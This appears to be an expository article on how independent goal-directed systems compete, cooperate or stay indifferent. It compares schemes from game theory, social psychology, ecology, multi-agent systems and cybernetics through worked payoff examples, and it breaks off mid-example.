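# Competition, cooperation and indifference between independent goal-directed systems

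## Goals, payoffs and effects: the terms needed

Two systems that each pursue their own goal can hinder each other, help each other, or leave each other unaffected. These three kinds of interaction are usually called competition, cooperation and indifference. Two bakeries on one street compete for the same customers. A bee takes nectar from a flower and carries the flower's pollen to the next one. A chess club in Lima and a dairy farm in Norway don't affect each other. Economists, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists study all three, often using game theory, the mathematics of interaction between agents with separate interests. The subject now also has practical importance because people and companies send AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) into places that other people's agents also use.

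Two systems compete when one's gain, or its use of a resource, lowers what the other can attain. They cooperate when they act so that each does better than it would without the other's contribution or restraint. They are indifferent when neither's actions change what the other can attain. All three terms are defined by effects, regardless of what either system intends.

### Goal-directed systems and their independence

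A goal-directed system is anything that selects its actions by how well they serve some goal. Animals, firms, AI agents and thermostats all qualify, though hardly anyone thinks a thermostat has desires. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) handles this case with an "as-if" approach, which compares a system's physical behaviour with what a theory of ideal rationality would prescribe. If the two roughly match, the system behaves as though it were an agent, regardless of what goes on inside it.

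Other researchers treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. MacDermott (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, builds a formal measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares what an agent achieves with what it could achieve:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{baseline}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{baseline}}$$

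The baseline is the performance of an agent that makes no use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent uses them fully, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. An agent that measures badly will not build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does the best its measuring allows, so weak results are poor evidence of a weak goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that looking for goals in behaviour or in a model's internal workings runs into technical and conceptual problems. They would rather study how goal-directedness emerges among interacting agents. These problems are serious for anyone trying to discover a system's real goal, but they matter less for judging how systems affect each other. Once an observer has assigned each system a goal, whether one system's actions help or hinder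 the other's goal is a factual question, though an observer who assigns the wrong goal will get the wrong answer.

One common way to assign the wrong goal is to mistake a means for an end. A terminal goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with a terminal one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice alone does not settle which. The difference matters for interaction as well. Someone who buys the last cabbage in the shop costs her nothing if she only wanted to be healthy and there are carrots left. (Some instrumental goals, as Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues, serve almost any terminal goal, which makes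 them a likely source of rivalry.)

Two systems are independent when each chooses for itself and serves its own goal. *Multiagent Framework*, a textbook chapter on AI systems with several agents, adds that each has its own information about the world and about the others, and that the outcome can depend on what all of them do. The chapter distinguishes such agents from "nature", which acts, perhaps at random, but has no preferences. A hailstorm that ruins a farmer is therefore not competing with her. The two arms of one robot are not independent, because a single controller moves both toward one goal.

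An independent agent need not be selfish. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) calls an agent self-interested if it has its own description of which states of the world it likes, which can include good things happening to others, and acts to bring those states about.

### Payoffs and the payoff table

A payoff, which game theorists also call utility, is a number that measures how well an outcome serves one system's goal. Its scale is arbitrary, because multiplying all of a system's payoffs by a thousand, or adding fifty to each, does not change the preferences they describe. Adding two systems' payoffs together, or saying that one lost more than the other gained, therefore requires an assumption about how their scales compare. Whether one system's payoff rose or fell does not depend on the scale.

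Two systems with two actions each have four possible outcomes, which fit in a two-by-two table. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's first example, two people share a network. Each picks software that either slows down when the network is congested or keeps sending at full speed. The payoffs are delays in milliseconds, written as negative numbers, with the row user's payoff first.

| | Other user slows down | Other user keeps sending |
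|---|---|---|
| **Row user slows down** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **Row user keeps sending** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

The row user has a shorter delay by continuing to send, whatever the other user does. Its payoff is 0 rather than −1 in the left column, and −3 rather than −4 in the right. The same holds for the other user, so both keep sending and both wait three milliseconds. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one can gain by changing only their own. Both users would be better off at −1 each, so moving there from the equilibrium would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. This game is called the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is defined by the order of the payoffs more than by their size.

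In a zero-sum game the two payoffs add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The standard example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each show a coin, and one takes both coins if the faces match while the other takes both if they differ. No Pareto improvement is possible in this game. At the opposite extreme, the players' payoffs are equal in every outcome, as when two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules and need only choose the same side of the road. The network users fall between these extremes. Their interests are partly shared and partly opposed, which game theorists call a mixed-motive interaction.

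### Testing for an effect

Varying system A's action while holding system B's fixed shows whether A raises, lowers or leaves unchanged B's payoff. Swapping the roles shows how B affects A.

In another of Shoham and Leyton-Brown's examples, Alice chooses how to spend an evening. Going to the club is worth 100 to her if Bob, whom she cannot stand, is elsewhere, and 10 if he is there. Staying at home is worth 50 wherever Bob goes. Bob's choice therefore changes her payoff by 90 if she goes to the club, but has no effect if she stays at home. He isn't trying to affect her, since he picks his evenings at random.

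Social psychologists call the average size of such an effect "fate control". Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, calculate it for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player receives 70 on average when the other cooperates and 30 when the other competes. The other's fate control is the difference, 40. They also describe a payoff table from earlier research in which player A's switch to the competitive option raises A's own payoff by 9 and lowers player B's by 30, while nothing B does changes A's payoff. Anyone who tested only B's effect on A, without swapping the roles, would report indifference and miss A's competition with B.

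Averages can also hide an effect. On a road without rules, a driver meeting another gets 0.5 on average whether the other keeps left or right. The other driver's fate control is therefore zero, but they may still crash, because the outcome depends on whether their choices match. *Interdependence* (Victor and Blackburn, 1987), which applies these ideas to departments within a company, uses the term "behaviour control" for an effect that depends on what the affected party itself does. On its account, a party is independent of another only when the other has neither kind of control over it. The test should therefore be run separately for each of the affected system's own actions.

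Two parties can affect each other strongly without being in conflict. Victor and Blackburn imagine a sales manager and a credit manager who must each approve or reject a customer's order. The managers affect each other equally strongly whether the customer is a doubtful credit risk or a reliable one. With the doubtful customer, sales would like to approve and credit would like to reject, so each manager's preferred decision hurts the other. With the reliable customer, both would like to approve, so each manager's preferred decision helps the other. Conflict requires interdependence, but it also depends on whether the actions each party has reason to take hurt or help the other.

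### Two robots and one charger

Two robots work in a warehouse. Robot A carries crates to the loading dock, and robot B carries parts to the workbenches. They share a charger that is available for 10 hours a day. Each robot's payoff is the percentage of its own daily deliveries that it completes, and the other robot's deliveries don't count toward it. A robot that gets only a fraction of the charging time it needs completes the same fraction of its deliveries.

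The charger is a rival resource because one robot's use of it leaves less for the other. The floor plan that both robots read is non-rival, since reading it doesn't use it up.

Suppose robot A needs 4 hours on the charger and robot B needs 5. Together they need 9 hours, one less than is available. A completes all its deliveries whether B charges for 5 hours or not at all, and the same is true the other way round. This is indifference, even though the charger is a rival resource, because there is enough charging time for both. B could still prevent A from charging by staying parked on the charger all day, so the relation counts as indifference only for the actions B has some reason to take.

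Now suppose the robots need 7 and 5 hours, for a total of 12, two more than the charger has. Each robot can claim either its full need or two hours less. If the claims total more than 10 hours, a timer cuts both by the same amount.

| | B claims 5 hours | B claims 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims 7 hours** | 86, 80 | 100, 60 |
| **A claims 5 hours** | 71, 100 | 71, 60 |

When A claims 7 hours, its payoff falls from 100 to 86 if B raises its claim from 3 hours to 5. When B claims 5 hours, its payoff falls from 100 to 80 if A raises its claim from 5 hours to 7, so the robots compete. Each does better by claiming its full need, whatever the other claims, so the top left cell is the Nash equilibrium. Unlike the network users, the robots have no other outcome in this table that is better for both, because all ten hours are already in use and one robot can gain an hour only if the other loses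 it.

The table omits the option of hauling the heaviest loads together, which would save each robot one hour. Their needs would fall to 6 and 4 hours, a total of exactly 10, and both robots would complete everything. The resulting payoff of 100 each is a Pareto improvement on all four cells. Hauling together is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither robot gains by switching to hauling alone. But hauling alone is an equilibrium too, because one robot cannot start hauling together by itself, so nothing so far guarantees that the robots will cooperate.

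Whether robot A is "better off" hauling together with robot B depends on what that outcome is compared with. Without B in the warehouse, A would have had its 7 hours and finished its work, so hauling together gains it nothing by that comparison and only repairs the harm of sharing. The definition of cooperation requires a comparison with the case where B is present and draws its charge but does not help. Compared with that case, hauling together gains A 14 points.

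Cooperation and competition can also overlap. If the two robots need 8 and 5 hours, hauling together reduces the total from 13 to 11. Both complete more than before, but they still compete over the one hour they are short.

### Structure, motive and behaviour

"Compete" and "cooperate" can describe the structure of a situation (which payoffs go with which actions), the motive of a system (what weight it gives the other's goal), or the behaviour an observer sees. Specialists use the words in all three ways, often without saying which they mean. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a teaching text, sorts situations into fully cooperative, fully competitive and mixed-motive. It sorts them by whether the agents' objectives overlap, so even "mixed-motive" describes structure here. When Wildschut and Insko call a choice competitive, they are describing behaviour. Shoham and Leyton-Brown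 warn that "noncooperative game theory" covers agents whose interests agree as well as agents whose interests clash. The name means only that the theory models individuals, whereas "cooperative" game theory models groups.

The same payoff structure can produce different behaviour. Wildschut and Insko had 398 students at the University of Southampton make a single choice in a payoff table, without communicating. They told some that they faced another student, and others that they belonged to a group facing another group. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, but students who believed they were in a group chose more competitively. A player's motive also cannot be inferred from the choice alone, because a player may compete out of greed, hoping to exploit a cooperator, or out of fear of being exploited.

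Systems with the same motive can also interact in different modes. The robots were unconcerned with each other throughout, but they moved from indifference to competition when their need rose by three hours, and cooperation became possible when there was a load that two could carry more efficiently than one. The economist Philip Wicksteed made a similar point about trade in a passage included in Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on “non-tuism” in economic relations (1910)*. People in business, he wrote, end up "mutually furthering each other's purposes because we are interested in our own". He called this attitude "non-tuism" to distinguish it from egoism. Someone who bargains hard on behalf of an orphanage is not an egoist, but she still gives the seller's goals no weight in the bargain.

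A system can also harm another while being indifferent to it. Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis (2019) point out in *Social Action in Socially Situated Agents* that the mere presence of a second system in a shared world can interfere with how the first achieves its goals. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* likewise starts with interference and dependence between agents in a common world, and only then introduces what the agents believe or want about each other's minds.

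Two systems can compete, cooperate and be indifferent to each other at the same time. *Multiagent Framework* describes two shops next door to each other. Both gain from a clean and inviting street, they compete for customers, and each may be indifferent to how the other arranges its store. Whether the shopkeepers are competitors therefore depends on which of these matters is at issue.

Even if each robot valued the other's deliveries as much as its own, their needs of 7 and 5 hours would still exceed the 10 available as long as they hauled separately. Concern for each other could change which robot went short, and it might lead them to haul together sooner. If they needed only 4 and 5 hours, a robot that wanted to hinder the other would have to act, for example by blocking the charger, before the other lost any deliveries.

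## How interactions between goal-directed systems have been classified

Psychologists, ecologists, computer scientists and researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) have each classified the ways two goal-directed systems can interact. Most of their schemes have a few categories with similar names, but the criteria for those categories differ. For example, two robots that are short of charging time are in conflict under one scheme and in a situation of cooperation under another.

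### How the goals are linked

The psychologist Morton Deutsch developed his theory of cooperation and competition in the late 1940s, as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Deutsch (1999), in *A Personal Perspective on the Development of Social Psychology*, recalls that he began by thinking about the risk of nuclear war and how the nations on the new United Nations Security Council would deal with one another. For the simplest case, he imagined two wild creatures meeting in a forest, with no history or expectations. According to Coleman (2018), in *Ten Major Scientific Contributions*, he concluded that whether they moved toward, against or away from each other would depend on how they saw their fates as linked.

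In the theory Deutsch published in 1949, two people's goals are positively linked if one person's success makes the other's more likely, and negatively linked if it makes the other's less likely. If one person's success doesn't affect the other's chances, the goals are not interdependent.

Depending on the grading rule, the same two students, with the same abilities and taking the same test, can be in cooperation, competition or indifference. Suppose they score 80 and 60. If both receive the average, 70, then ten more points for the weaker student raise the stronger student's grade by five. If only the better score earns an A, the stronger student keeps her A until the weaker student's score passes 80. If grades follow a fixed scale, neither student's score affects the other's grade.

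Deutsch's early experiments compared the first two rules in introductory psychology courses. In half of the classes, members of each group competed with one another for grades on a curve, and in the other half, every member received the group's average. Disagreements arose under both rules, but as Coleman reports, students graded on a curve tended to treat them as fights to win and went on the attack, while students who shared a grade tended to treat them as problems to solve together. Deutsch explained such differences by three processes. When people's goals are positively linked, one person's action can substitute for another's, so they have reason to accept each other's influence and to like each other. All three are less likely when the link is negative.

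Later researchers added the third rule, usually calling it "individualistic" learning. Deutsch counts hundreds of studies that compared the three and describes their results as quite consistent. Students who learned cooperatively became more helpful and committed to one another, got better at seeing things from another's perspective, thought better of themselves and their teachers, and usually learned more of the subject. Deutsch's own theory started much of that research, and the findings concern people in classrooms. Robots that share a charger won't become suspicious of each other when charging time is short, but the rule that turns their actions into payoffs still determines how their goals are linked, as it does in other goal-directed systems.

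Among people, cooperation and competition can also reinforce themselves. After nearly a decade of laboratory studies of conflict, Deutsch proposed his "crude law of social relations". According to this law, cooperation produces trust, openness and helpfulness, which make further cooperation more likely, and competition produces suspicion, threats and poor communication, which make further competition more likely. Coleman explains that Deutsch called the law crude because the predicted effects did not always appear.

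Whether a link between two systems is positive or negative also depends on which goal an observer looks at. *Cooperation, Competition, and Conflict*, a handbook chapter, describes two children who each wanted to be the first to water the garden with a hose. They tugged at it until neither could use it, then started punching each other, and no flowers got watered. The children's goals conflicted only over who went first, since both could have watered the garden in turn.

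### What each side gains or loses

Ecologists classify the interaction between two species by the effect each has on the other. They mark an effect with a plus if it helps the affected species survive and reproduce, a minus if it hurts that species, and a zero if it makes no difference. With three possible signs for each species, there are nine combinations, or six if the order of the species doesn't matter.

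| Signs | Ecologists' name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +/+ | Mutualism | A bee feeds on a flower and pollinates it |
| +/0 | Commensalism | An egret eats insects that grazing cattle stir up |
| +/− | Predation or parasitism | A fox eats a rabbit |
| 0/0 | Neutralism | A desert cactus and a deep-sea squid |
| −/0 | Amensalism | Cattle trample beetles without noticing |
| −/− | Competition | Two bird species need the same few nest holes |

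The first, fourth and last rows correspond to cooperation, indifference and competition. The other three have different signs on the two sides, and Deutsch's three kinds of link have no separate names for them. (Ecologists also have equations for how strongly two species compete, whereas the signs record only the direction.)

NC State's *Chapter 6*, a teaching text, defines competition more narrowly than in everyday speech, as an interaction in which both organisms require a resource in limited supply and both lose fitness. Competition therefore requires a shortage as well as a shared resource, which is consistent with the case of the two robots that needed only 9 of the charger's 10 hours.

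Ecologists usually assign signs by comparing a world that contains the other species with one that doesn't, whereas the three modes are based on comparing different actions of a system that is present. The two robots that made up for a shortage of charging time by hauling together therefore count as 0/0 (neutralism) under the ecologists' comparison, but as +/+ when their actions are compared.

Predation shows the same difference. Foxes do better in a world with rabbits, which is why the fox gets a plus. But anything a rabbit does to save itself, such as running faster or staying near its burrow, deprives the fox of a meal. If the signs were based on the actions each animal has reason to take, both would be minus, because fox and rabbit hinder each other. An ecologist needs the first comparison to work out what happens to foxes if the rabbits die out, but predicting how the two will behave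 when they meet requires the second.

### Goals, resources and skills

Links and signs describe an interaction but do not explain why it takes the form it does. In *Les Systèmes Multi Agents* (1995), a French textbook on multi-agent systems, the computer scientist Jacques Ferber tried to derive the form from three conditions: whether the agents' goals are compatible, whether there are enough resources for both, and whether each has the skills to reach its goal alone.

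Goals are incompatible if satisfying one rules out satisfying the other. If agent A wants the state *p* and agent B wants the state *q*, this means:

$$\text{satisfied}(\text{goal}(A, p)) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{satisfied}(\text{goal}(B, q))$$

It follows that if B gets *q*, A cannot have got *p*. A couple has incompatible goals if one wants their joint holiday in the mountains and the other wants it by the sea. Resources include money, tools, energy, space and time. They are insufficient when the agents want the same ones at the same time and place, as when two robots have to recharge at one socket. A single agent has sufficient skills to fetch bread from the bakery, but not to build a space shuttle.

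Two possible answers to each of three questions give eight situations.

| Goals | Resources | Skills | Situation | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Sufficient | Sufficient | Independence | People pass on a wide pavement | Indifference |
| Compatible | Sufficient | Insufficient | Simple collaboration | Specialists pool what they know | Cooperation |
| Compatible | Insufficient | Sufficient | Obstruction | Cars in heavy traffic | Cooperation |
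| Compatible | Insufficient | Insufficient | Coordinated collaboration | Designing and making an industrial product | Cooperation |
| Incompatible | Sufficient | Sufficient | Pure individual competition | A running race | Antagonism |
| Incompatible | Sufficient | Insufficient | Pure collective competition | A relay race | Antagonism |
| Incompatible | Insufficient | Sufficient | Individual conflict over resources | An animal defends its territory | Antagonism |
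| Incompatible | Insufficient | Insufficient | Collective conflict over resources | A war over land | Antagonism |

Hanachi's course notes, *Interactions dans les Systèmes Multi-Agents*, contain the same table. An English summary on an Imperial College London page mistakenly lists coordinated collaboration under incompatible goals.

The running race shows that competition doesn't require a shortage of anything material. Every runner has a lane and the ability to finish, and their goals conflict only because there is one first place, which a larger stadium would not change. But Ferber notes that the conflict between the cars in the third row would disappear with more space or fewer vehicles. A scheme that calls both cases "competition" hides the fact that they call for different remedies.

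Ferber's decision to class the third row as cooperation is harder to accept. In his own account of a traffic jam, each driver is a nuisance to the others. Under the definition that compares payoffs, drivers who slow one another down are competing for road space. He can call their situation cooperative because he assumes that all agents are benevolent and will help each other or look for a compromise when resources run short. That assumption is reasonable for an engineer who designs every agent in a system, but it fails for independent agents, each of which may have reason to claim as much road or charging time as it can get.

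Ferber's obstruction row makes sense only if two goals count as compatible whenever both could be achieved with enough resources. The two robots that need 12 hours from a 10-hour charger then belong in the same row as the cars. Their goals are incompatible under the formula taken literally, because the robots cannot both complete all their deliveries by hauling alone. But they would move to the seventh row only if each wanted the charger for itself alone.

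His third condition has a gap too. Between tasks that one agent can do and tasks that need several, Ferber describes tasks that one agent can do but that go better with help, such as repairing a car. The table has no column for them. The robots' heaviest loads are a case of this kind, but their row records sufficient skills and gives no hint that hauling together would be worthwhile. (The computer scientists Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein sorted encounters by the deals open to the agents, which does bring out gains of this sort.)

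Ferber also points out that the classification of an interaction can change with the level of analysis. A firm as a whole may be a case of collaboration while its employees compete for a post or get in each other's way. Wolves that hunt deer together cooperate with one another, but their relationship with the deer is antagonistic.

### Two controllers acting on one system

The engineer Helmut Nechansky began with control theory, in which a controller measures something, compares the result with a goal-value, and acts if the two differ. Textbook problems usually have one controller and one controlled system, such as a thermostat and a room. In *Elements of a cybernetic epistemology*, Nechansky (2007) identified three possibilities when two controllers act on the same system: conflict, hierarchy and cooperation. He added a fourth, the niche, for the textbook case in which a controller has a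 system to itself.

Two thermostats in one room can illustrate all four. Thermostat A has a setting of 19 °C and thermostat B a setting of 23 °C, and each runs its own unit, which can heat or cool. The room starts at 12 °C. At first both units heat, and the room warms faster than either could manage alone. Above 19 °C, A begins to cool while B goes on heating. Suppose each unit's power is proportional to its distance from its setting, with the same constant *k*, and that no heat leaks out of the room. At temperature *T* the total heating power is

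$$k(19 - T) + k(23 - T) = k(42 - 2T)$$

The temperature stops changing at 21 °C, where A cools at a power of 2*k* and B heats at the same power. The room is still two degrees from each thermostat's setting. Making both thermostats twice as sensitive doubles *k*. The room stays at 21 °C but each unit runs at twice the power, so better controllers only increase the energy used in the conflict.

In a hierarchy, A follows B's setting instead of its own, so the room settles at 23 °C and the waste stops. If both adopt a setting of 21 °C, they cooperate in Nechansky's sense, because they pursue a mutual goal. The temperature is the same as during the conflict, so they also cooperate in the sense of each doing better only if their payoffs include the energy bill. A wall across the room would give each thermostat a niche.

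Nechansky (2016), in *The four modes of coexistence in psychology and group dynamics*, distinguishes the modes by what the parties try to do. In a conflict, both try to enforce their own goal-values against the other. In a hierarchy, at least one party submits to the other's goal-values. In niches, the parties avoid or minimise interaction, and in cooperation they negotiate mutual goals as equals. He notes that Russell Ackoff and Fred Emery had reached a matching list in 1972 by asking which of two adaptive systems adapts to the other. A may try to force B to adapt, A may adapt to B, both may adapt, or neither may. But if A tries to force B to adapt and B successfully resists, neither adapts, which is also how Ackoff and Emery describe independence. Telling a stalemate from a peaceful niche therefore also requires asking whether the two systems are acting on the same thing, a question that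 comes from Nechansky's analysis of the shared controlled system.

*The interaction matrix* (Nechansky, 2016) also connects the modes to what each party wants from the start. A party can set goals for the other, set no goals, pursue its own goals alone, or seek mutual goals. Combining the two parties' options gives a table of sixteen cells, each of which limits the modes that can follow. If A sets goals for B, the result is a hierarchy when B has no goals and conflict when B wants to pursue its own.

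Nechansky regards the four modes as covering every basic possibility, and supports this by matching them to descriptions of behaviour from many traditions, including Plato's three-part soul and the three *gunas*, or qualities of character, of Hindu thought. This support is weak because a description needs only one of the features he lists, and nothing that contradicts them, to count as a match. The bee and the flower are harder to fit into the scheme. They depend on each other, so they do not live in separate niches, but they have not negotiated a mutual goal, and neither submits to the other or tries to impose anything on it. The traders Wicksteed described, who further each other's purposes for their own reasons, fit the scheme only if the bargain itself counts as a mutual goal.

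The modes can also turn into one another. In the 2007 paper, Nechansky describes two "power cycles" that lead to a hierarchy. One hierarchy ends a conflict by force and the other secures cooperation peacefully, but both contain the source of a future conflict. *The four modes of coexistence in social systems* (Nechansky, 2017) does not trace such changes because it deals only with static descriptions of societies and organisations.

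### The same cases under each scheme

Applying each set of criteria to the same cases shows where the schemes differ. The signs in the second column follow the ecologists' method of comparing how each party fares when the other is present and when it is absent. The first-named party's sign comes first.

| Case | Signs | Deutsch's links | Ferber | Nechansky | Three modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
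| Engineers on separate projects | 0/0 | None | Indifference | Niche | Indifference |
| Two runners in a race | −/− | Negative | Antagonism | Conflict | Competition |
| Two robots short of charging time | −/− | Negative | Cooperation (obstruction) | Conflict | Competition |
| Bee and flower | +/+ | Positive | Cooperation | No clear place | Cooperation |
| Fox and rabbit | +/− | Negative | Antagonism | Conflict | Competition |
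| Cattle and beetles | 0/− | Negative, one way | Antagonism | No clear place | Competition, one way |
| Egret and cattle | +/0 | Positive, one way | Unclear | No clear place | No place |
| Manager and an employee who adopts her targets | Depends on the pay | Depends on the pay | No separate place | Hierarchy | Depends on the pay |

The schemes agree on the engineers and the runners. They differ on the robots because Ferber's classification depends on whether both goals could succeed in better circumstances, while the others depend on what happens in the actual circumstances. They also differ on the bee and the flower, because Nechansky's definition of cooperation requires a mutual goal and the others require only a mutual benefit.

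### What a single label leaves out

The egret benefits from the cattle one-sidedly, and the definitions of the three modes don't cover this kind of relation. It isn't indifference, because the cattle's grazing lets the egret attain more. It isn't cooperation, because the cattle gain nothing, and it isn't competition, because neither animal loses.

One-sided harm falls under competition, but the word suggests a contest, and the beetles are not in a contest with the cattle. Nothing the beetles do affects the herd, so they cannot retaliate and have nothing to offer in a bargain. Two bird species that need the same nest holes, by contrast, can hurt each other equally. Describing two systems only as competing therefore leaves unclear whether the harm is one-sided or mutual.

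Calling a predator and its prey competitors describes the chase correctly but is misleading about its consequences, because the predator depends on there being prey. Two rival shops would each gain if the other closed, but a fox would starve if the rabbits disappeared. The fox therefore has a stake in there being rabbits, though not in the survival of the one it is chasing. A parasite can have an even stronger stake in keeping its particular host alive.

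Submission raises a different problem because it concerns whose goal is pursued rather than who gains. An employee who adopts her manager's sales targets in return for good pay may leave them both better off, while a prisoner who works under threat is worse off. Nechansky would call both relationships hierarchies, but comparing their payoffs would put them in different classes. Some evidence supports treating rank as a separate question. Coleman describes a survey by Deutsch and two colleagues that identified four basic dimensions in how people perceive relationships. One ran from cooperative and friendly to competitive and hostile, and another from equal to unequal. The other two were intensity and formality. A relationship can therefore be cooperative and unequal, like that of a parent and a small child, or competitive and unequal, like that of a guard and a prisoner. The survey measured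 perceptions, so it doesn't show how payoffs are related, but it suggests that people do not see hierarchy as a point between conflict and cooperation.

Complete submission falls outside this subject because a system that has no goals of its own and only carries out another's, somewhat like a robot's second arm, has no separate payoff to raise or lower. Two independent systems can form a hierarchy only if one defers to the other on some particular matter while keeping its own goal.

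Several writers have recorded the two directions separately. Westaby and Parr (2020), in *Network goal analysis of social and organizational systems*, draw a separate link from each person to each goal, which can show that the person is pursuing the goal, supporting someone else's pursuit of it, or obstructing it. A colleague who helps with a project and gets no help in return is shown by one supporting link, with none in return. Nechansky (2022), in *The dyadic utility space and the interaction*, draws each action as an arrow on a plane, with one party's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. The arrow's angle shows the intended combination of payoffs, and its length shows the strength of the action. An arrow pointing up and to the right represents an action intended to benefit both parties, and one pointing down and to the right represents an action intended to benefit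 oneself and harm the other. An arrow along an axis represents an action intended to change only one party's payoff. The ecologists' signs correspond to these directions but record actual effects rather than intended ones. The plane can also show size, which numerical measures of conflict use.

A single word is enough when the test gives the same answer in both directions, or when the difference would not affect any decision. The warehouse manager deciding whether to buy a second charger needs to know only that her robots compete for the first one. To decide which robot's deliveries should wait, she also needs to know how much each robot loses to the other and how much she values each kind of delivery.

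## Measuring conflict and common interest in one interaction

Most interactions mix competition with cooperation. For example, two robots may cooperate to haul loads but compete for charging time because the time available is an hour less than they need. Game theorists and psychologists have proposed several ways to calculate this mixture from a payoff table. These methods give different results because they measure different things.

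*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) uses the example of two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Every day each vendor takes a cart to either the airport, which has 80 customers, or the beach, which has 200. If they pick the same place, they split its customers equally. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and Vendor 2 makes $1. The table gives their daily profits in dollars, with Vendor 1's first.

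| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach than at the airport, wherever the other goes, so both go to the beach. Vendor 1 earns $300 there and Vendor 2 earns $100. If Vendor 2 went to the airport instead, they would earn $680 between them rather than $400. But Vendor 2 would earn only $80 of that, so he has no reason to move unless Vendor 1 pays him.

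### Splitting a game into two parts

Kalai and Kalai split any such game into one part in which the players' interests coincide and another in which they clash. Let *A* be the table of Vendor 1's payoffs and *B* the table of Vendor 2's. The common-interest part pays both vendors the same amount *C* in each cell. The zero-sum part pays Vendor 1 an amount *Z* and Vendor 2 the opposite amount, −*Z*. Together they must add up to the original payoffs:

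$$A = C + Z, \qquad B = C - Z$$

Adding the two equations gives 2*C* = *A* + *B*, and subtracting them gives 2*Z* = *A* − *B*. There is therefore exactly one way to make the split:

$$C = \frac{A+B}{2}, \qquad Z = \frac{A-B}{2}$$

In every cell, *C* is the average of the two payoffs and *Z* is half of Vendor 1's lead over Vendor 2.

| Vendor 1, Vendor 2 | Common-interest part (*C*) | Zero-sum part (*Z*) |
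|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 80 | 40 |
| Airport, beach | 220 | 20 |
| Beach, airport | 340 | 260 |
| Beach, beach | 200 | 100 |

Each part is easy to solve separately. In the common-interest game, both vendors want the largest number, which is 340. In the zero-sum game, Vendor 1 wants *Z* to be large and Vendor 2 wants it to be small. She does better at the beach wherever he goes, and once she is there he chooses the beach too, because that holds her to 100 instead of 260. The zero-sum game is therefore worth 100 to her and −100 to him. Adding the two results gives what Kalai and Kalai call the cooperative-competitive value, or "coco value":

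$$(340, 340) + (100, -100) = (440, 240)$$

To reach it, Vendor 1 goes to the beach and earns $600, Vendor 2 goes to the airport and earns $80, and Vendor 1 pays $160 to Vendor 2. Each is $140 better off than if both had gone to the beach.

The zero-sum game only helps to set the payment, by measuring how well each vendor could do against the other if they failed to agree. The vendors never play it. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai give a simpler case, in which one player can give up $1 so that the other gains $3. She would normally decline, but under the coco value she gives up the $1 and receives $2 in return, which leaves each of them with a gain of $1.

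Kalai and Kalai also prove that the coco value is the only solution that meets a short list of conditions. One condition is that the players' total payoff is as large as possible. Another is that an extra option never makes the player who has it worse off. Nash equilibrium can violate the second condition, because one player's extra option may change what the other player does.

The longer paper extends the value to players who have different information. In one example, a second pair of vendors earn $1 and $2 per hot dog and can sell 40 at the airport or 100 at the beach. Their coco value is $95 and $145. If the beach instead has demand for 200 hot dogs on sunny days and none on cloudy days, with equal chances of each, and only Vendor 1 knows the weather in advance, the value becomes $115 and $145. Average demand at the beach is still 100, so Vendor 1 gains $20 from the forecast and Vendor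 2 loses nothing.

### What the value assumes

The vendors need a binding agreement, because otherwise Vendor 1 could keep her $160 once Vendor 2 had set up at the airport. They also need some way to pay each other. Two warehouse robots whose only goals are their own deliveries could agree on when each one recharges, but they have nothing like money to hand over afterwards.

The method also requires payoffs in a common unit, usually money, and players who care only about the average amount they receive. A vendor who would rather have a certain $100 than an even chance of $220 does not meet the second requirement. The unit matters because the method adds and subtracts the two players' payoffs. If Vendor 1's payoffs were recorded in dollars and Vendor 2's in cents, the largest average would be in the cell where Vendor 1 goes to the airport and Vendor 2 goes to the beach. Following the formula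 would then earn them $440 in total instead of $680.

Even when all of these assumptions hold, the coco value does not measure how much the players' interests conflict. Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, propose an index for that purpose, which uses the same split into two parts. In an online appendix, they compare the second pair of vendors with two other games that have the same coco value, 95 and 145. In one, the second player gets 50 more than the first in every cell, so both players want the same cell. In the other, one player always gains at least 350 while the other player loses at least 150.

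Their index does distinguish the three games. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Competitiveness and Cooperativeness* (2019), relates the index to the share of the variation in payoffs that comes from the zero-sum part. One simple way to calculate such a share is to sum the squared deviations from the average in each part. By this method, the zero-sum share is 51% for the second pair of vendors, 0% for the game with a fixed lead, and over 99% for the game with large losses.

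### Why the split has no place for indifference

A violinist in Oslo and a juggler in Lima each decide whether to perform or rest. Performing earns the violinist $4 and the juggler $2. Resting earns them nothing, and neither person's choice affects what the other earns.

| | Juggler performs | Juggler rests |
|---|---|---|
| **Violinist performs** | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Violinist rests** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

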